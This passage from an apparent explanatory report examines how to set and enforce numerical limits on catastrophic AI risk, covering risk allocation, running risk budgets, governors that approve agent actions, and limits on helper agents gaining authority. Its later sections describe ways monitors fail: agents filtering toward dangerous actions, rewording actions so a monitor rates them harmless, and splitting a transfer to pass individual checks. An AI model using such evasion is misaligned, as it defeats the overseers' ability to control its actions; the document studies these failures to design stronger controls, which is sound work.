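Both answers are millions of times looser than Russell's. In Jones's model, society cannot make AI safer before using it, so it can avoid the risk only by giving up the growth. The model also leaves out the people who would have lived later.

Longer lives are a stronger argument for taking risks than higher consumption. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 60 million avoidable deaths. Someone who counts every present life equally and ignores future ones could accept up to 0.75 percentage points of extra extinction risk to get AI a year earlier. This is an upper limit, since no technology is likely to end all deaths at once. But it explains why a person who cares only about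 saving lives might still reject a limit of one in a hundred million.

### Risk that exists anyway

Kent discusses an "asteroid test" that some people involved in the collider decisions had considered. An artificial risk passes the test if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about 10^-9 to 10^-8 a year. Kent rejects the test because one danger doesn't excuse adding another that is easy to avoid. He observes that everyone alive will probably die within 120 years, yet an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing to natural deaths.

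If AI would reduce other extinction risks, those risks affect how much AI risk is tolerable. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, or 9.5 percent over a century, and AI would halve the yearly risk. The century's risk from those dangers would fall to 4.9 percent, so a one-time AI risk of 4 percent would leave humanity slightly safer overall. This argument requires evidence that the AI would prevent wars or pandemics, and it fails if a few more years of safety work could bring the same benefit at a lower risk.

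Yudkowsky's bar is an extreme form of this argument, in which the existing danger is other people's AI.

### Consent

People accept far more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those others impose on them. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that they accept about a thousand times as much. Passengers on an automated aircraft have agreed to some risk, but the people under its flight path have not. Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe could kill, including people who never use AI, has likewise not agreed to the risk.

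Nobody can ask eight billion people individually for their consent, so it has to come through public institutions. Koessler and colleagues mention public consultation as one way to set a limit, and the US nuclear regulator used it for its safety goals. Consultation could also loosen a limit, because a public that understood the risk might accept more of it for the sake of medical progress than an expert committee would. Until someone consults the public, a company that cites people's willingness to drive cars as evidence of how much AI risk they will tolerate is relying on a choice they made about a different kind of risk.

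### Future generations

Kent gets from 10^-15 to 10^-22 by counting the people who would never be born. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living 100 years, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives, ten million times as many as it would end directly.

Economists often give less weight to later benefits. If each year counts 1 percent less than the one before, the whole future is worth only about 100 years at today's population, or ten billion lives. That is roughly the number already counted, so the factor of ten million shrinks to about two. By contrast, British radiation policy gave people at any time in the future at least as much protection as people alive now.

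Kent admits that it is unclear who bears the loss when people never exist. He suggests the simpler question of whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet livable. Anyone who says yes values the future highly, since the number of immediate deaths is almost the same.

Future people benefit from progress but gain little from having it sooner. If humanity has a billion years left, reaching a better world one year later loses about a billionth of the total benefit. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion. The corresponding figure was as high as 0.75 percent when only present lives were counted, so much of the disagreement over δ depends on whether future people count.

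### Counting only the risk one developer adds

Some of the harm a limit covers would happen even without a given company's involvement. Koessler and colleagues recommend that where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, the limit should usually apply to *marginal risk*, the increase that the company's decision causes. They want the increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. For a danger that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control, they see no existing risk to subtract.

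The size of the increase depends on whether a company compares a new model with a world without AI, its own previous model or its competitors' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different baselines, including human performance. A company can leave almost any amount of risk out of the comparison by choosing a different baseline. Suppose a company lets each new model raise the yearly probability of a catastrophe by up to 0.2 percentage points over the previous model, and each one raises it by 0.1 points. The next fifty models would all pass, but together they would raise the yearly probability by 5 points.

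When several companies compete, a limit on each one's marginal risk can still allow a high total risk. If ten companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total risk is 65 percent. If one of them stops, the risk from the other nine is still 61 percent. Each company's marginal risk is therefore only about 4 percentage points, so all ten could meet a marginal limit of 5 points. A company's contribution also appears smaller when the others are more reckless. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might all behave recklessly because each expects the others to.

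The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, and that some made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

A company can reply that pausing alone would only lower the risk from 65 to 61 percent, and might raise it if a less careful competitor took its place. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to pause, but it can't show that 65 percent is acceptable, and someone has to decide what total is acceptable for the industry as a whole. When any of several companies could cause a catastrophe, a limit on marginal risk alone doesn't limit the total. A regulator could set one limit for the total and use marginal risk to decide which company's activities to restrict first.

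### What companies and the EU state

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) must define risk tiers and explain when they would accept the risk from a model. The tiers must be measurable and must refer to the model's capabilities. Companies may add probability estimates but don't have to. The code sets no maximum probability.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it sets no limit on the probability of such harm. Its "High" threshold refers to capabilities that "significantly increase" existing risks, and its "Critical" threshold to a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework 10 percent on their criterion for combining scenarios with probabilities.

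Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) judged the chance that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible, and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) used almost the same words. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 percent, while another might take it to mean one in a million. Without numbers, nobody can add up the risks from different companies and check the total against δ.

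Some numbers in safety policies are pass marks for tests rather than limits on the risk of catastrophe. xAI's risk management framework (2025) requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests and to lie less than half the time on an honesty test. How often a model answers restricted requests affects the probability of catastrophe, but so do the number of people asking and what they can do with the answers.

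The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who considered evidence up to June 2026, found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. They advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

### From a yearly limit to a single action

Suppose a regulator set a yearly limit on a company's total risk of catastrophe. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that by July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, which is about 9.4 × 10^11 a year, or roughly a trillion. By the union bound, a company that handles a trillion messages a year stays within the limit if the risk from each message is at most a trillionth of the limit.

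| Yearly limit | Where the figure comes from | Share per message |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | US benchmark for core damage | 10^-16 |
| 10^-8 | Russell's proposal | 10^-20 |
| 10^-15 | Kent, counting present lives only | 10^-27 |

Even the largest of these shares is too small to confirm by counting failures. The shares for actions are smaller still, because one message to an agent can set off many actions. If each message led to 100 tool calls, a yearly limit of 10^-4 would leave 10^-18 for each call, or 10^-19 if ten companies of the same size had to share the limit.

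Part of the limit also has to cover dangerous dispositions. Suppose the company releases two model versions a year and sets aside half of the 10^-4 for this risk. Each version may have at most a one-in-40,000 chance of a disposition that would cause the catastrophe. The other half leaves 5 × 10^-17 for each message.

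## Dividing a total risk limit among actions

*Risk allocation* means dividing a total risk limit into shares for separate actions before taking them. If a yearly limit is split equally among a trillion messages, each message is allowed almost no risk. The shares don't have to be equal, though, and a good division lets a system do more useful work at the same total risk.

### From one joint constraint to many individual ones

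Let δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ be the shares of n planned actions, and suppose that:

> P(action i causes the catastrophe) ≤ δᵢ for every i, and δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ δ

By the union bound, the probability that any of the actions causes the catastrophe is then at most δ. The planner has replaced one joint constraint with n individual ones.

Individual constraints are much easier to check than a joint constraint. Ono and colleagues point out that the joint constraint on their aircraft requires an integral over many dimensions, with no closed formula. An individual constraint involves a single distance at a single moment, and with Gaussian disturbances it becomes a safety margin. A constraint allotted a 0.1 percent chance of violation requires a margin of 3.1 standard deviations, while 0.01 percent requires 3.7 and one in a million requires 4.8. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI agents, so their operators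 have to estimate how much each test or approval step lowers the risk.

The new constraints are sufficient but not necessary for meeting the total limit. If the risk in both steps of the hospital example comes from a single hidden fault, the plan is within the limit of 0.001. But each step needs a share of at least 0.0006, and the two shares total at least 0.0012, so no division of the limit allows the plan.

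### Equal and unequal shares

Many earlier planners gave every constraint the same share of the total risk limit. Ono and colleagues show the drawback with a racing car that must keep its probability of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent. Equal shares produce the same margin all along the track. A good driver stays close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the route, and leaves a wide margin on the straight, where staying close would save no time.

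An AI agent's actions differ even more in risk. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which eight are irreversible, about the proportion in Anthropic's sample. Dividing the total risk limit δ equally gives each call δ/1,000. If outside controls prevent the other 992 calls from causing the catastrophe, each irreversible call can have δ/8, 125 times as much.

When several kinds of work carry real risk, the best way to split the total limit depends on how much value each kind gains from the risk it is allowed. Suppose a company uses an agent for software releases and database clean-ups. Permitting more risk lets the agent skip slow checks and finish more work, with diminishing returns. If the company permits a risk of δ₁ for releases and δ₂ for clean-ups, the releases are worth 3√δ₁ million dollars and the clean-ups are worth √δ₂ million dollars. The total limit δ is one in 10,000.

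| Split of the limit | Releases | Clean-ups | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $21,213 | $7,071 | $28,284 |
| Everything to releases | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| 9 to 1 | $28,460 | $3,162 | $31,623 |

The 9-to-1 split gives the most value, about 12 percent more than equal shares. At the best split, moving a little risk from one kind of work to the other gains nothing, so the two value curves must have the same slope. The slopes are 3/(2√δ₁) and 1/(2√δ₂). Setting them equal gives √δ₁ = 3√δ₂, so δ₁ = 9δ₂.

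### The price of risk

This common slope is the *price of risk*, the value of the extra work that a slightly higher risk limit would allow. In the example, it is $158 for each extra one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Under equal shares, an extra one-in-a-million chance is worth $212 in releases but only $71 in clean-ups, so moving that much risk from clean-ups to releases gains about $141.

The price also helps to check δ. If the last one in a million of risk allows work worth $158, that risk is worth taking only if the catastrophe would cost less than $158 million. If it would cost more, the company should use less than its full limit. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare say that planners normally benefit from using all the risk the limit permits. That advice suits a planner who cares only about performance within the limit, but not one who also counts the expected harm.

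Equalizing the marginal value per unit of risk across actions works only if returns diminish and the company can adjust the risk smoothly, but many actions are all-or-nothing. Suppose the limit is 10 units of risk. A payroll update is worth 60 and uses 6 units, while a search update and a billing update are worth 45 each and use 5 units each. The payroll update has the highest value per unit of risk, but it leaves too little room for either of the others. The search and billing updates together use all 10 units and are worth 90.

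### Iterative risk allocation

Real plans can have hundreds of constraints and no simple formula for value. Ono and Williams (2008), in *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, therefore split the problem into two stages, one that chooses the shares and one that finds the best plan for those shares. Their method, iterative risk allocation, alternates between the two. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020), in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, use it to plan how one spacecraft docks with another:

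1. Give every constraint an equal share of the limit.
2. Find the best plan that respects these shares.
3. Calculate how much risk the plan really takes at each constraint. A constraint is *binding* if the plan uses its whole share, and *slack* if some of the share is left over.
4. Cut the share of each slack constraint part of the way down to the risk the plan really takes there.
5. Divide the freed risk equally among the binding constraints.
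6. Return to step 2, and stop when the plan no longer improves noticeably.

Suppose the racing track has one corner and three straights, so each starts with a share of 0.025 percent. The best plan uses the whole share at the corner but only 0.005 percent on each straight. Lowering each straight's share halfway towards the risk it uses leaves it with 0.015 percent. This frees 0.03 percent in total, which raises the corner's share to 0.055 percent. If the car still takes only 0.005 percent on each straight, the next round raises the corner's share to 0.07 percent.

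No round makes the plan worse, because cutting a slack share doesn't rule out the current plan, which wasn't using that risk, and enlarging a binding share only adds options. The shares never add up to more than the limit, so the planner can stop after any round with an acceptable plan.

The method is less dependable when the planner also has to choose how the system will respond to disturbances. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, warn that two-stage methods are then not guaranteed to converge, even to a plan that is only better than its close neighbours. Their own method lets the planner choose from a list of responses worked out in advance. This limitation matters for AI agents, which constantly adjust their actions to what they have just seen.

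The best split can be extremely uneven. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) simulates two unmanned aircraft fighting a forest fire, a tanker that drops water and a reconnaissance aircraft that monitors the flames. Both work better at low altitude, where they are more likely to crash, and losing either one counts as failure. With the total risk of failure limited to 0.1 percent, the best plan gave 99.2 percent of the permitted risk to the tanker and 0.8 percent to the reconnaissance aircraft. The tanker took 99.9 percent of its share directly above the fire and flew as high as it could before and after. The split was so uneven because the simulation penalized height above the fire 100 times as heavily for the tanker.

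### What the union bound gives away

The shares add up to δ, but the true risk of the plan may be lower, and the difference is permitted risk that the planner can't use. As with the 1,000 actions considered earlier, the size of the difference depends on how the failures are related. Ono and colleagues put it at zero if no two failures can happen together, at most about δ²/2 if failures are independent, and (n − 1)/n of δ if all n failures always happen together.

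Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be nearer the favourable end, because an aircraft that hits one obstacle doesn't then hit another. But *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (Jia, Hug and Shen, 2020) calls the loss "still significant" in power grid planning, where a single wrong forecast could overload several lines at once.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) measured the loss by comparing an exact method with an older one based on the union bound, from *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues). In one set of tests, a simulated vehicle had to keep its travel cost low while random disturbances pushed it towards unsafe areas. In another, a fishery had to catch as much as possible over 100 time steps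 without letting the stock fall below 13 units.

| Task | Required probability of staying safe | Exact method | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first layout | 90% | Cost 7,260 | Cost 7,580 |
| Vehicle, second layout | 60% | Cost 4,122 | Cost 5,822 |
| Vehicle, second layout | 10% | Cost 1,522 | Cost 4,113 |
| Fishery | 75% | Catch 130.13 | Catch 121.69 |

In the first layout and the fishery, Schmid and colleagues tuned both methods to the same true level of safety, so the differences of 4 and 7 percent come from the plans alone. In the second layout, the older method also used the union bound to judge whether a plan was safe enough. When they measured safety exactly instead, the older method's cost at the 10 percent requirement fell from 4,113 to 3,330. If they had used the union bound to judge plans for the fishery, none would have been acceptable.

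Part of the exact method's advantage comes from behavior that would be undesirable in an AI system. The exact method counts only whether a violation has occurred, so after the first one it optimizes its objective function without any safety constraint. The older method uses the union bound, which counts every unsafe moment, so it steers the vehicle back to safety after a violation.

The tests also allowed failure probabilities of 10 to 90 percent, far above any tolerable δ for a catastrophe. Schmid and colleagues note that the loss disappears as the attainable safety approaches 100 percent. If δ is one in 10,000 and failures are independent, the loss is at most about five in a billion.

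A small δ doesn't help much if the failures share a cause. Suppose 100 equally valuable actions all depend on one hidden fault. Dividing the limit equally allows each action a risk of only δ/100, although each could carry the full δ without the total exceeding the limit. If value grows with the square root of risk, the operator loses 90 percent of the possible value. An operator who knows about the common cause can avoid this loss by budgeting for the fault once instead of separately for each action.

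### When the number of actions has no limit

If the system may go on acting forever, equal shares are impossible, and the shares need a finite sum. Schmid and colleagues mention that many planners for endless tasks limit only the risk at each step instead. An operator who wants to keep the total within δ can use a shrinking schedule such as:

> δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²) for the t-th action

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly δ. With δ = 10^-4 the schedule gives:

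| Action t | Share of action t | Left for all later actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 3.9 × 10^-5 |
| 2 | 1.5 × 10^-5 | 2.4 × 10^-5 |
| 3 | 6.8 × 10^-6 | 1.7 × 10^-5 |
| 10 | 6.1 × 10^-7 | 5.8 × 10^-6 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 × 10^-11 | 6.1 × 10^-8 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.1 × 10^-17 | 6.1 × 10^-11 |

The schedule gives the first action 61 percent of the total risk limit and the first ten together 94 percent. Dividing the limit equally among a million actions would give each 10^-10, and the schedule gives less than that from the 780th action onward. An agent that needs to deploy an important patch as its millionth action would be allowed almost no risk in doing so.

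Schedules that shrink more slowly leave more risk for later actions. Shares proportional to 1/((t + 1) × ln²(t + 1)) also have a finite sum, and they give the millionth action 2.5 × 10^-13, about 4,000 times as much as the faster schedule does. The shares in any schedule with a finite sum must still shrink towards zero.

Numbering only the dangerous actions helps more. If one tool call in 125 is irreversible and the rest can't cause the catastrophe, the millionth call is only the 8,000th that needs a share. Under the original schedule, its share is 125² (about 16,000) times as large as it would be if every call were numbered.

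An operator can also set a new limit for each year, as the nuclear benchmarks do, and divide it among that year's actions. Late actions can then have as much risk as early ones, but the total risk across all years has no cap. A limit of one in 10,000 per year allows a risk of about 1 percent over a century.

### Several systems and several developers

The two firefighting aircraft can divide the risk limit between them without a central planner. In Ono and Williams's procedure, a program sets a penalty per unit of risk, and each aircraft's planner calculates how much risk to take at that penalty. The program raises the penalty if the total exceeds the limit and lowers it if some of the limit is unused. In the firefighting test, the resulting objective value was within 0.01 percent of a central planner's. In a separate speed test with eight agents, the procedure took 37.5 seconds on average,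 compared with 318.5 seconds for central planning.

In the earlier example, the total demand for risk from releases and clean-ups would be 2.5 times the limit at a price of $100 per one-in-a-million risk, but only 62.5 percent of the limit at $200. At $158, demand equals the limit, and the risk is split 9 to 1 between them.

Each share can be divided again. Each aircraft divides its share among its own constraints, and a company could divide its share among model versions, deployments and tasks. The union bound holds at every level, so the total risk stays within δ as long as the parts of each share add up to no more than that share.

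This arrangement needs someone to set the total and assign the shares. A single owner can do that for a fleet of agents. Competing AI developers have no common owner, so either a regulator must assign their shares or the developers must agree on them.

Dividing the limit is harder when new developers can enter. If ten developers each hold δ/10 and an eleventh receives the same amount, the total rises to 1.1δ. To stay within δ, the regulator can cut every share to δ/11, which reduces each existing developer's share by 9 percent. It could instead reserve, for example, 20 percent of δ and give the first ten developers 8 percent each. The reserve would then cover two more developers at that share but not a third. Applying the shrinking schedule to developers would leave room for any number of them, but the first would get 61 percent of δ and the tenth only 0.6 percent because it arrived later.

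Trading allows a new company to take on risk without raising the total risk limit. Suppose the releases and clean-ups belong to two separate companies, and a third company arrives whose work is worth 2√δ₃ million dollars. The best split becomes 9 to 1 to 4, and the price of risk rises from $158 to $187. Total value rises by 18 percent, but the two established companies together lose about $4,900. The third company's work is worth about $10,700, so it could compensate them in full and still gain.

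Ono and Williams assume that no agent can influence the price, which is unlikely to hold for a handful of large developers. An established company might refuse to sell risk it doesn't need in order to keep a competitor out. A regulator could prevent this by auctioning shares that expire after a year, so that newcomers can bid in the next round. But companies would bid according to their own profits, and most of the people exposed to the risk would not take part in the auction.

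## Keeping a running account of risk during operation

Risk allocation fixes each action's share of the total risk limit δ before work begins, but an AI agent often doesn't know what it will need to do until it has started. An operator can instead start with the whole of δ and subtract each action's risk from what remains just before the action happens.

### From a proposed action to a debit

In Wang's scheme, a program called the governor stands between the agents and every action that could cause the catastrophe. It handles each request in the same order:

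1. An agent proposes an action. The governor records who asked, for what action and with which details, and nobody can change these afterwards.
2. The governor rejects the request if it breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on sending data to certain addresses.
3. It obtains a harm bound, a stated upper limit on the probability that the action causes the catastrophe.
4. It compares the harm bound with what remains in the account.
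5. If the bound fits, the governor subtracts it and then authorizes one execution. If it doesn't fit, the governor refuses or asks for a narrower request.

Suppose δ is 10 in 100,000 and earlier actions have used 7. An agent asks for permission to change any table in a customer database, a request with a harm bound of 5 in 100,000. Only 3 remain, so the governor refuses. The agent then asks to change a single table, with a bound of 1 in 100,000. The governor approves, leaving 2.

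Checking the balance and debiting it have to be a single operation, because two agents may request risk budget at the same moment. If both see a balance of 3 and each then spends 2, they exceed the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler check the accounts of the agent, its workflow and the owner of the fleet together, and reserve the amount in all three or in none. In a test on one computer, this took a median of 2.6 microseconds, though a version that survives crashes would also have to write every debit to a log.

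They also simulated a circuit breaker that stops the purchasing agents once their observed losses reach the owner's limit. Losses ended 3 percent above the limit when the breaker received loss data instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when the data arrived 50 time steps late. A breaker that triggers only after a loss cannot prevent the first catastrophe.

A shared account also limits the damage from split tasks. In another simulation, an attacker divided a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass every individual check, and the whole sum went through. Adding the shared account reduced that to $459,000, however finely the attacker divided the transfer.

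A risk remains after a human approves it. Wang treats an approved request as a new request, which still needs a harm bound and a debit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge approved exceptions to a separate account and leave the ordinary budget unchanged. A separate account works for a company that knowingly accepts a larger financial loss, but if the event is a catastrophe, δ has to cover the exceptions too.

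### Whether a safe outcome earns a refund

If the agent changes the table and nothing goes wrong, the 1 in 100,000 stays deducted from the account, because δ limits the probability of catastrophe as judged before the work began. That probability includes every risk the agent takes, whatever the outcome. If each safe outcome returned its risk to the account, the agent could take a risk of δ with every action. With δ at one in 10,000, the total risk over 10,000 such actions would be 63 percent.

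*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a racing car that must keep its probability of crashing on two sharp curves to at most 10 percent. Driving at 100 miles per hour on the first curve carries a 10 percent risk, as does driving at 90 on the second. Driving at 70 is safe on both. The planner chooses 100 for the first curve and 70 for the second, which uses all of the permitted risk. If the car gets through the first curve, the planner plans again with a new 10 percent limit and chooses 90 for the second. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent, although each plan met the limit when the planner made it.

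Surviving the first risk does slightly increase the remaining budget. If the car had taken only a 5 percent risk on the first curve, it could take a risk of (0.10 − 0.05)/0.95, or 5.26 percent, on the second, because the second risk matters only in the 95 percent of cases where the car gets that far. With δ at one in 10,000, this adjustment adds at most about 0.01 percent to the remaining budget, so the operator can ignore it.

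A full refund makes sense if someone cancels the action before it affects the outside world. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also refund an action after successful compensation, for example when a supplier takes back an order. Undoing an action that risks catastrophe can only remove the danger that still lies ahead. An operator who withdraws an hour-long permission after ten minutes could recover the charge for the remaining fifty minutes, provided each minute had its own valid harm bound.

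A safe outcome can also lower the harm bound of the next action. If both steps in the hospital example depend on one hidden fault, a harmless first step lowers the second step's bound to zero. The first step's bound still counts against the risk budget, but the second step adds nothing to the total.

### Risk budgets for vehicles

Many robots use *receding horizon control*: they plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step, observe the result and plan again. A planner that looks N steps ahead with a new limit each time can, in the worst case, take N times the intended total risk. Huang and colleagues' method, Risk Budget RHC, prevents this by carrying one account over from plan to plan. It guarantees:

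> P(collision within T steps) ≤ b + gT

Here b is the initial budget and g is the amount added at each step. An operator sets g to zero to set a limit for a single task, or b to zero to limit the rate of collisions, such as to a certain number per million steps.

At each step, the planner looks for the best plan whose risk fits within the remaining risk budget. It then carries out the first action and subtracts two risks from the budget: the probability of a collision at the next step, and the probability of a collision during an emergency stop, in case the planner can't find an acceptable plan after that step. If no plan fits, the vehicle brakes, and the planner has already subtracted the risk of braking.

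This contingency plan works because Huang and colleagues count a stationary vehicle as safe, even if another vehicle then hits it. An AI agent may have no equivalent safe state. In the grid example, halting partway may be more dangerous than never starting, so the operator would have to set aside enough of the risk budget before the first upgrade to either finish the work or reverse it.

The first experiment simulated a vehicle meeting another that was turning left at a junction in a trailer yard. The limit on the probability of collision was 1 percent, and each method had 1,000 trials.

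| Method | Collisions | Navigation cost |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, never revised | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| New plan and new limit at each step | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| New plan at each step, based on optimistic forecasts | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Risk Budget RHC | 1.0% | 24.02 |

The planner that renewed its limit stayed well within 1 percent because the junction has only one risky event, while the racetrack has two. Risk Budget RHC had 10 collisions and the optimistic planner had 15, which is weak evidence that one is safer than the other.

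In a second simulation, with three vehicles and a limit of one in a million, Risk Budget RHC had a 9.6 percent lower cost than the planner that renewed its limit. No method had a collision, but 1,000 trials are far too few to test such a low limit. Huang and colleagues also ran the method on a real truck among virtual obstacles, with an initial budget of one in 100,000 and an increase of one in a million per step. If a step lasts one second, the increases add up to the initial budget after ten seconds and to a permitted risk of 0.36 percent after an hour. Periodic increases let a system keep working, but they leave the total risk without a cap, as does a limit that renews every year.

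### Charging agents when they gain authority

Language-model agents can create helpers, which can create helpers of their own, so nobody knows in advance how large the resulting tree will be. Wang's method, Progressive Risk Vesting, deducts from the risk budget when a helper is activated, not when it is created. *Activation* means giving the helper an action or permission that could cause the catastrophe. Until then, the helper works in a sandbox and uses computing time but none of the risk budget.

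If each helper carries the same charge under both rules, any plan that fits the budget when the operator charges at creation also fits when the operator charges at activation, because only some helpers ever gain authority. Wang simulated an agent that generates several candidate solutions, scores each one somewhat inaccurately and activates the one with the best score. The risk budget was 5 percent and each charge was 1 percent, so charging at creation allowed at most five candidates. When the operator charged at activation, the agent did best with 14 candidates, and the average value of its work was 5.75 percent higher. The gain depends on the scores being informative and on extra candidates taking few resources to generate.

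A parent agent can also divide its risk budget among its children, but it must not give each child the whole balance. If it did so with ten children, the tree could use ten times δ.

### Why the total stays within the limit

Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th activation causes the catastrophe, and let aᵢ be the harm bound charged for it. Wang's theorem requires that:

> P(Hᵢ | everything known before activation i) ≤ aᵢ for every i, and a₁ + a₂ + … ≤ δ in every possible run

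The probability that any activation causes the catastrophe is then at most δ. By the union bound, this probability is at most P(H₁) + P(H₂) + …. Each P(Hᵢ) is the probability of Hᵢ given the history before activation i, averaged over all possible histories. In each history that probability is at most aᵢ, so P(Hᵢ) is at most the average of aᵢ. The probability of catastrophe is therefore at most the average of a₁ + a₂ + …, which is at most δ because the sum never exceeds δ.

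The agents may choose each action based on everything that has happened so far, the tree may grow to any depth, and failures may be related in any way. The proof doesn't require the shares to be fixed in advance, because the governor can choose each aᵢ just before the activation. But the proof assumes valid harm bounds, and Wang doesn't show how to obtain them.

### When a correct average is too low

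A harm bound must remain valid given all the information used to select the action. Suppose half of all candidate actions are harmless and the other half each have probability 2r of causing the catastrophe. A monitor that reports r for every candidate is right on average. But if the parent agent can recognize the dangerous actions and activates only those, each activation carries a risk of 2r.

A parent might do this without bad intent, for example by handling easy cases itself and passing on the difficult ones. If r is one in a million and δ is one in 10,000, the account would allow 100 activations. Their harm bounds would add up to δ, but their true risks would add up to 2δ. Wang notes that the same filtering can happen at every level of the tree. If the risk doubled at each of ten levels, the account would understate it by a factor of about 1,000.

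Operators often set a monitor's threshold using records of what agents proposed before the monitor was in place. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that these records may not predict how well the monitor will work once it starts blocking actions, because an agent may respond to a refusal by proposing something else. An attacker may also reword a dangerous action so that the monitor rates it as harmless. A program can check some rules exactly, such as a daily cap on the money sent to one recipient, but it takes judgement to decide whether an email contains personal data or to estimate the probability that an action causes a catastrophe.

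*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) avoids the selection problem by bounding the risk of the whole run at once. A filter restricts which actions an agent can take. Logs of how the environment responded to such actions are then used to calculate an upper limit on the probability that any agent behind the filter reaches an unsafe state. The limit holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so a company can replace the model without recalculating it. But the limit is valid only while the environment behaves roughly as it did in the logs. The uncertainty also shrinks only with the square root of the number of logs, so making it a thousand times smaller takes a million times as many.

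### When authority spreads faster than it dies out

Wang also calculates what can happen without a budget if agents with authority pass it on. The *authority reproduction rate*, R, is the average number of helpers that each such agent gives authority. If an agent creates three helpers on average and one in five gains authority, R is 0.6. In the model, the number of helpers that an agent gives authority follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, and each agent with authority independently causes the catastrophe with probability p.

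Let h be the probability that neither an agent nor any of its descendants causes the catastrophe. The agent itself must cause none, and the same must hold for the branch below each helper, so:

> h = (1 − p) × e^(−R(1 − h))

The total risk is 1 − h, where h is the largest solution between 0 and 1.

| Authority reproduction rate | Total risk at p = 0.005 | Total risk at p = 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
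| 1 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

At a rate of 0.6, the chain of authority soon ends. It contains 2.5 agents on average, so the total risk is about 2.5p when p is small. At a rate of 1, the total risk is roughly proportional to the square root of p, so making each agent 500 times safer reduces the total risk only about 22-fold. At a rate of 1.4, the chain has a 51.10 percent chance of never ending, and if it never ends, making each agent safer only postpones the catastrophe.

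These calculations are synthetic and don't measure how often deployed agents cause harm. Real chains can't be endless, and agents built on the same model don't fail independently. Even so, the calculations give operators a reason to limit how many helpers gain authority instead of how many are created. A running account limits the total risk whatever the reproduction rate. If δ is 1 percent and each activation is counted as 0.5 percent, the account stops the tree after two activations.

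### Accounts of expected harm and of danger scores

The first experiments with running accounts for language-model agents track quantities other than the probability of catastrophe. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, estimate the expected harm of an action by multiplying its probability of failure by a score from 0 to 1 for how bad the failure would be. Their system uses this estimate to decide whether the agent may act immediately or must first go through a check, a sandbox or human approval. An optional ledger adds up the expected harm of the actions taken without these safeguards. When the total for a task would exceed 0.08, the system sends further actions to one of the safeguards.

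They tested this in a simulation with 20 repetitions of 6,000 tasks, each with 20 actions. Fifty-eight percent of the actions only read data, 28 percent were reversible and 14 percent were irreversible. Every method except the one in the table's first row used the same amount of computing for safeguards.

| Method | Tasks with a seriously harmful failure | Actions sent for human approval |
|---|---|---|
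| No safeguards | 32.8% | 0% |
| Safeguards for the actions most likely to fail | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Safeguards for the actions with the highest expected harm | 5.8% | 12.6% |
| CASEL without the ledger | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL with the ledger | 11.8% | 4.3% |

The ledger made the results worse. Once it was full, it sent later low-risk actions through safeguards that would have done more good on dangerous actions elsewhere. This is evidence against using a ledger to distribute a fixed amount of checking. It is weaker evidence against a hard limit, because the CASEL ledger redirects actions instead of refusing them. The simulation also relies on assumed success rates for each safeguard, such as human approval catching 96 percent of failures.

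The ledger's guarantee requires each charge to be at least as large as the true expected harm, but the charge was too small for 54 percent of the actions taken immediately. This is unsurprising, since an estimate that is right on average will often be too low. The errors mostly cancelled out, and the actual harm from these actions exceeded the budget by only 2 percent. However, about half of all harm came from actions that had gone through a safeguard, which the ledger didn't count.

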